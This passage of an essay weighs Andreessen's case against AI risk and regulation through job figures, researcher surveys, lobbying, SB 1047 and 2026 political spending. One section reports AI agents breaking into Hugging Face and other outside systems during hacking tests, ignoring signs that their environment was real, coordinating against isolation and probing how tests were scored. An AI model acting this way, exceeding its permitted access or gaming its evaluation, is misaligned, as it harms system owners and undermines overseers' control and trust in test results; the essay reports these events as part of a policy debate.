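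Job loss is easier to judge because governments count jobs. Andreessen argues that the "lump of labour" fallacy lay behind two recent scares, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Total employment has therefore grown, as Andreessen's theory predicts, though this does little for graduates who wanted office jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause. The decline also began when few companies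 were making much use of chatbots. The figures therefore don't refute Andreessen, but they don't support his confidence that technology will never destroy jobs either.

There are only estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high figures, which pulled the mean well above the median.

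Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines presented the result as a belief "researchers" share, when half of those who answered gave 5% or less. About 15% of the people invited took part. Grace and colleagues checked whether worried researchers were more likely to respond and found that most groups took part at similar rates, but they could not ask the people who didn't respond. Publishing papers on AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. The survey is three years old, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that Grace, who leads the series, ran it again in 2024.

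The answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the median answer before the event was about 50%, but people who go to such events are already interested in the subject. The survey of researchers is much better evidence, and it shows that belief in a sizeable risk is common in the field, though not that the belief is correct.

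### Andreessen's reasons for dismissing the danger

One of Andreessen's three arguments that the danger is negligible is that people who fear it resemble an apocalyptic cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserts references to AI in square brackets. The definition fits some activists, but it also partly fits Andreessen, who calls AI possibly the most important and best thing civilisation has ever created and expects it to remake the economy. The survey's typical respondent is an AI researcher who thinks extinction unlikely but possible, which is not how members of doomsday cults usually talk. Even if some believers do behave like a cult, that is a reason to check their arguments carefully, not evidence that the arguments are wrong.

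Andreessen's "category error" argument, that a machine doesn't want anything, addresses the danger itself. His essay contrasts AI, which people build, own and control, with animals, which evolved to fight for survival. This is a fair answer to films in which a machine becomes conscious and hates humanity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who agreed with much of the essay, replied in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023) that it doesn't address the worry that people may fail to control models as they reach human level and beyond.

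The worry about AI doesn't require a living machine. A chess program wants nothing in the human sense, but it still picks moves that lead to checkmate and will take any piece that stands in the way. The worry depends on whether a system chooses actions that bring about some result, including actions its makers would have forbidden had they thought of them. Andreessen assumes the point in dispute when he says that people control AI.

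Both sides can cite events from 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and worked together. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

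People who fear loss of control can say that this is the behaviour they predicted. The software pursued a task past the limits its makers intended, and it didn't have to come alive or hate anyone to do so. Andreessen can answer that people had asked these systems to hack and then failed to contain them, and that nobody died. Luccioni and LaCroix make a related point about Hugging Face. They think talk of "rogue" agents presented a security failure by OpenAI as a quirk of the machine, when the ordinary law on product safety and corporate responsibility should apply. Both readings fit the facts, but the incidents weaken the claim that AI can't act against its makers' wishes because it has no wishes of its own.

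They also bear on his third argument, that the fear is unscientific because nobody can say what would falsify it. In 2023 he told Thompson that one sign of danger would be AI systems seizing control of their computers, and agents have since got into machines they had no permission to use. So at least one part of the theory, that capable systems will sometimes get around the limits set for them, is testable, and the test results contradict Andreessen.

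The step from there to extinction is much harder to test. Forecasts with dates help a little. Suppose someone is evenly split between Williams's 70% and a rival forecast of 5%. If three years pass with no regulation or slowdown and humanity survives, their confidence in Williams should fall from a half to about a quarter, because his forecast gave that outcome a 30% chance and the rival gave it 95%. A forecast of 10% is harder to discredit. If someone is evenly split between that forecast and zero risk, a decade of survival would lower their confidence in the 10% forecast only from 50% to about 47%. Andreessen is right that such a claim is nearly impossible to refute by waiting. But years of safety would also barely confirm his own view, and only extinction, which nobody would survive to observe, could decisively refute it.

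## Who gains from AI regulation: the "Baptists and bootleggers" claim

Andreessen's third claim is about who profits from the alarm. The theory behind it comes from Bruce Yandle, an American economist who took a government job in 1976 reviewing proposed regulations. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls that he had planned to teach regulators some economics, but found that companies didn't always oppose costly rules and that some feared he would get rid of them.

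Yandle concluded that companies often want protection from competitors, and that a well-designed rule can provide it while seeming to serve only the public. His example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Andreessen's essay instead uses national Prohibition in the 1920s. The logic is similar, but the Sunday law better shows how much a rule's details matter. Yandle points out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers, who want less competition rather than less alcohol, would not support a ban on Sunday drinking.

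The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and then check that the authorities enforce it. The bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Yandle argues that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone.

He also lists signs that bootleggers are involved, such as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, "grandfather clauses" that exempt existing businesses, and rules that prescribe a particular technology. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because clean western coal had lost much of its advantage.

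Unlike bootleggers, who ignore the Sunday law, an AI company that asks for regulation will have to obey it. The company therefore gains only if the rule hurts its rivals more.

### How Andreessen applies the theory

Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and kept out start-ups and open-source software, which anyone can download and modify. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too, and names universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets as sources of that money.

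This last group doesn't fit the theory well. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself, while a university researcher draws the same salary whether or not Congress passes a law. Some campaign groups depend on donors who are worried about AI, so their staff have an interest in keeping donors worried, but that is not an interest in shutting out competitors. Andreessen's evidence is also poor. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its links and found a Stanford project that reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. He said that describing such work as paid attacks was "a plain old lie".

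Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The banks did grow, but he measures from 2008, so the growth he counts includes mergers that regulators arranged during the crisis, before the law existed, such as JPMorgan's purchase of Washington Mutual.

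A shortage of new competitors would be better evidence, and the United States did go from over 100 new banks a year to almost none. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2014 that the weak economy and low interest rates would have caused at least three quarters of this fall without any change in regulation. Yandle is also less gloomy than Andreessen. He ended his 1983 article by noting that the saloon had survived perhaps a century of agitation by bootleggers and Baptists and was usually open on Sundays.

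### What OpenAI asked for

If Andreessen is right, large AI companies should be seeking rules that shut out smaller rivals. His best evidence is the testimony OpenAI's Sam Altman gave to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government consider licensing or registering AI models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". At the hearing he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Gorrell, in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing*, reported that the scheme would ideally cover companies such as Google and OpenAI but not smaller, open-source models.

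The exemption addresses part of Andreessen's complaint, but it would protect small companies only while their models were too weak to compete with OpenAI's. A start-up that caught up would need a government licence, while OpenAI would already have one and a working relationship with the agency.

In Europe, OpenAI asked for less regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a paper, obtained by Perrigo, that the company sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were drafting the EU's AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a label that brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The version of the Act that the European Parliament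 approved in June 2023 left out that amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties.

This is ordinary lobbying by a company that wants fewer obligations, which doesn't fit the idea of a company inviting regulation to build a cartel. But it shows that a large company can gain from the details of a law. Microsoft and Google also lobbied over the Act, and wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that use AI for risky purposes, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models.

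By May 2025 Altman had changed his message in Washington too. Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony that month as "worlds away" from 2023. He praised American entrepreneurship and urged senators to keep doing what had worked. When a senator asked about requiring government approval before companies release powerful models, he said that would be disastrous, so if he wanted a licensing cartel in 2023, he was no longer pursuing one.

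### California's SB 1047

Companies' positions on an actual bill are better evidence than their speeches. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, along with expensive modifications of such models. It required developers to publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks, pay for outside audits and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. It also let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules.

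OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, though on Andreessen's theory the biggest companies should have welcomed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill too. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

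Andreessen's side had a serious argument about competition. Many start-ups build their products on models that larger companies release for free. If Meta feared being sued over what strangers did with its models, it might stop releasing them, which would hurt start-ups even though the bill didn't cover them. Wiener's amendments shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model, which reduced this risk but didn't remove it.

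Andreessen could also reply that OpenAI and Google rejected the bill because it offered them no protection, and that they would have backed a licensing scheme. Yandle's bootleggers do care about such details. But if supporting a rule and opposing it both prove that a company wants a cartel, no evidence could refute the theory. A fairer test is to look for Yandle's clues, such as stricter limits for newcomers. SB 1047 did the opposite. It had no licences, and it spared companies that spent less than $100 million training a model and no more than $10 million modifying a large one.

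In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it too requires more of established companies than of new ones.

### Who paid for what in 2026

In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network began with around $100 million and wants a single set of light national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* adds that such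 groups aim to punish politicians who promote state rules.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money is not used on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

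AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. This was the most they spent on any competitive November race. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Political contributions were larger than this spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, treats both networks as a threat to democracy, but the two networks want different things, and that difference matters for Andreessen's theory. In 2023 he warned that the heads of big AI companies would use regulation to protect themselves.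 By 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping him oppose regulation.

Anthropic fits the theory better because it is a leading company that pays to promote stricter rules. But the spending alone doesn't make it clear that Anthropic would benefit commercially. Stricter safety rules might hurt it less than its rivals because it already does much of what the rules would require, but they would still restrict its own products.

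### The proposals to slow AI

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slowing AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. In a second part in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would come to control the rules meant to restrain them.

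Some of Amodei's proposals fit that charge better than others. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because competitors could catch up while it waited. The power to block training is closer to Altman's earlier licensing proposal. Officials could use it against a newcomer as easily as against Anthropic, which would know them better. Nobody can tell how far a law would favour established companies without seeing its text.

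Anthropic has also drafted such a text, a variation on an existing proposal called the Frontier Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the leaked bill, which he found stronger than that proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. His criticism is more damaging than Sacks's remark because he shares Anthropic's stated fears and has looked at the details.

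People who want tougher regulation make a similar complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside monitors to bank regulators, since bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection because it includes a power to block training. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. People who fear capture can therefore support a law while wanting companies kept out of drafting it.

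Companies can also restrict competition without any law, by agreeing to slow down. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, but the companies do have an incentive to agree, because if they all slow down, each can spend less on developing AI without losing customers to the others.

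### Whether the fears came before the companies

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies to people who think AI companies invented the danger of AI to win favourable regulation. Alexander argues, among other things, that experts outside the companies are just as worried, as surveys of researchers suggest, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

His most specific evidence is about dates. In October 2013, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei discussed strategy with other people who worried that superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped companies could cooperate so that competition didn't push safety aside. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told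 *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and win. Altman also raised the danger early, describing superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a blog post in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Amodei made up his fears to help Anthropic. His 2026 proposal to slow the race also resembles what he wanted in 2017, when he had no company to protect. But sincere people can write rules that favour them. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous, and that his own company is the most careful, will naturally want rules that such a company can meet and careless rivals can't. He may not notice that these rules also make him richer. Alexander's dates therefore show that Amodei is a Baptist, in Andreessen's terms, but he could also be a bootlegger.

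Owning an AI company doesn't determine what someone says about the danger of AI. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

### Andreessen's own interest

Andreessen asks readers to look at who profits from regulation but never applies the question to himself. Jacobs objected that Andreessen gets paid more as AI succeeds. At the end of the essay on the a16z website, Andreessen calls AI engineers heroes and says his firm is thrilled to back as many of them as it can, which is also the firm's business.

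In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) say they are defending start-ups against large companies that "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They promise to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. The concern is legitimate, because heavy compliance costs can hurt small companies. It also matches Andreessen and Horowitz's financial interest, and not all of their allies are small. Sledge describes the backers of Leading the Future as OpenAI's president and its investors.

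Yandle's theory also applies to campaigns against regulation, which need a moral case and money too. Andreessen makes the moral case when he calls AI development an obligation to our children, and he has supplied $25 million. His rule that anyone paid to promote panic is probably a bootlegger should apply equally to anyone paid to promote calm.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, looked for interested parties behind the attacks on people who warn about AI. He collected over 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. The attacks rose sharply after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that reached a huge audience. Many came from accounts linked to the AI industry (including Andreessen Horowitz), the White House or political groups, but Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties.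 His data show that interested parties amplified the criticism, but not that they coordinated it, since unpaid critics would respond to a famous resignation at the same time as paid ones.

### What a motive can show

A motive affects how much we should trust someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and its maker warns you that it is. If the maker would give this warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 50%. If the maker profits from alarm and would give the warning 60% of the time even when there is no danger, your estimate should rise only to about 14%. If the maker would give the warning regardless, your estimate should stay at 10%. The profit motive makes the warning weaker evidence of danger, but it gives you no reason to think the model is safer than you did before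 the warning.

The same reasoning applies to an investor who says that AI is safe. It also gives extra weight to people who risk a loss by speaking. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Andreessen tells readers to judge worried AI builders by what they do, not what they say. By that test Kokotajlo and Coxon are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

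A company's motives are more useful for judging the regulation it supports than the danger it warns about. Its interests can shape a law's thresholds, exemptions and penalties, but they can't change what an AI system is able to do. Edison, for example, had a stake in direct current, which was a reason to distrust the ban he wanted on alternating current, but not his warning that the wires were dangerous.
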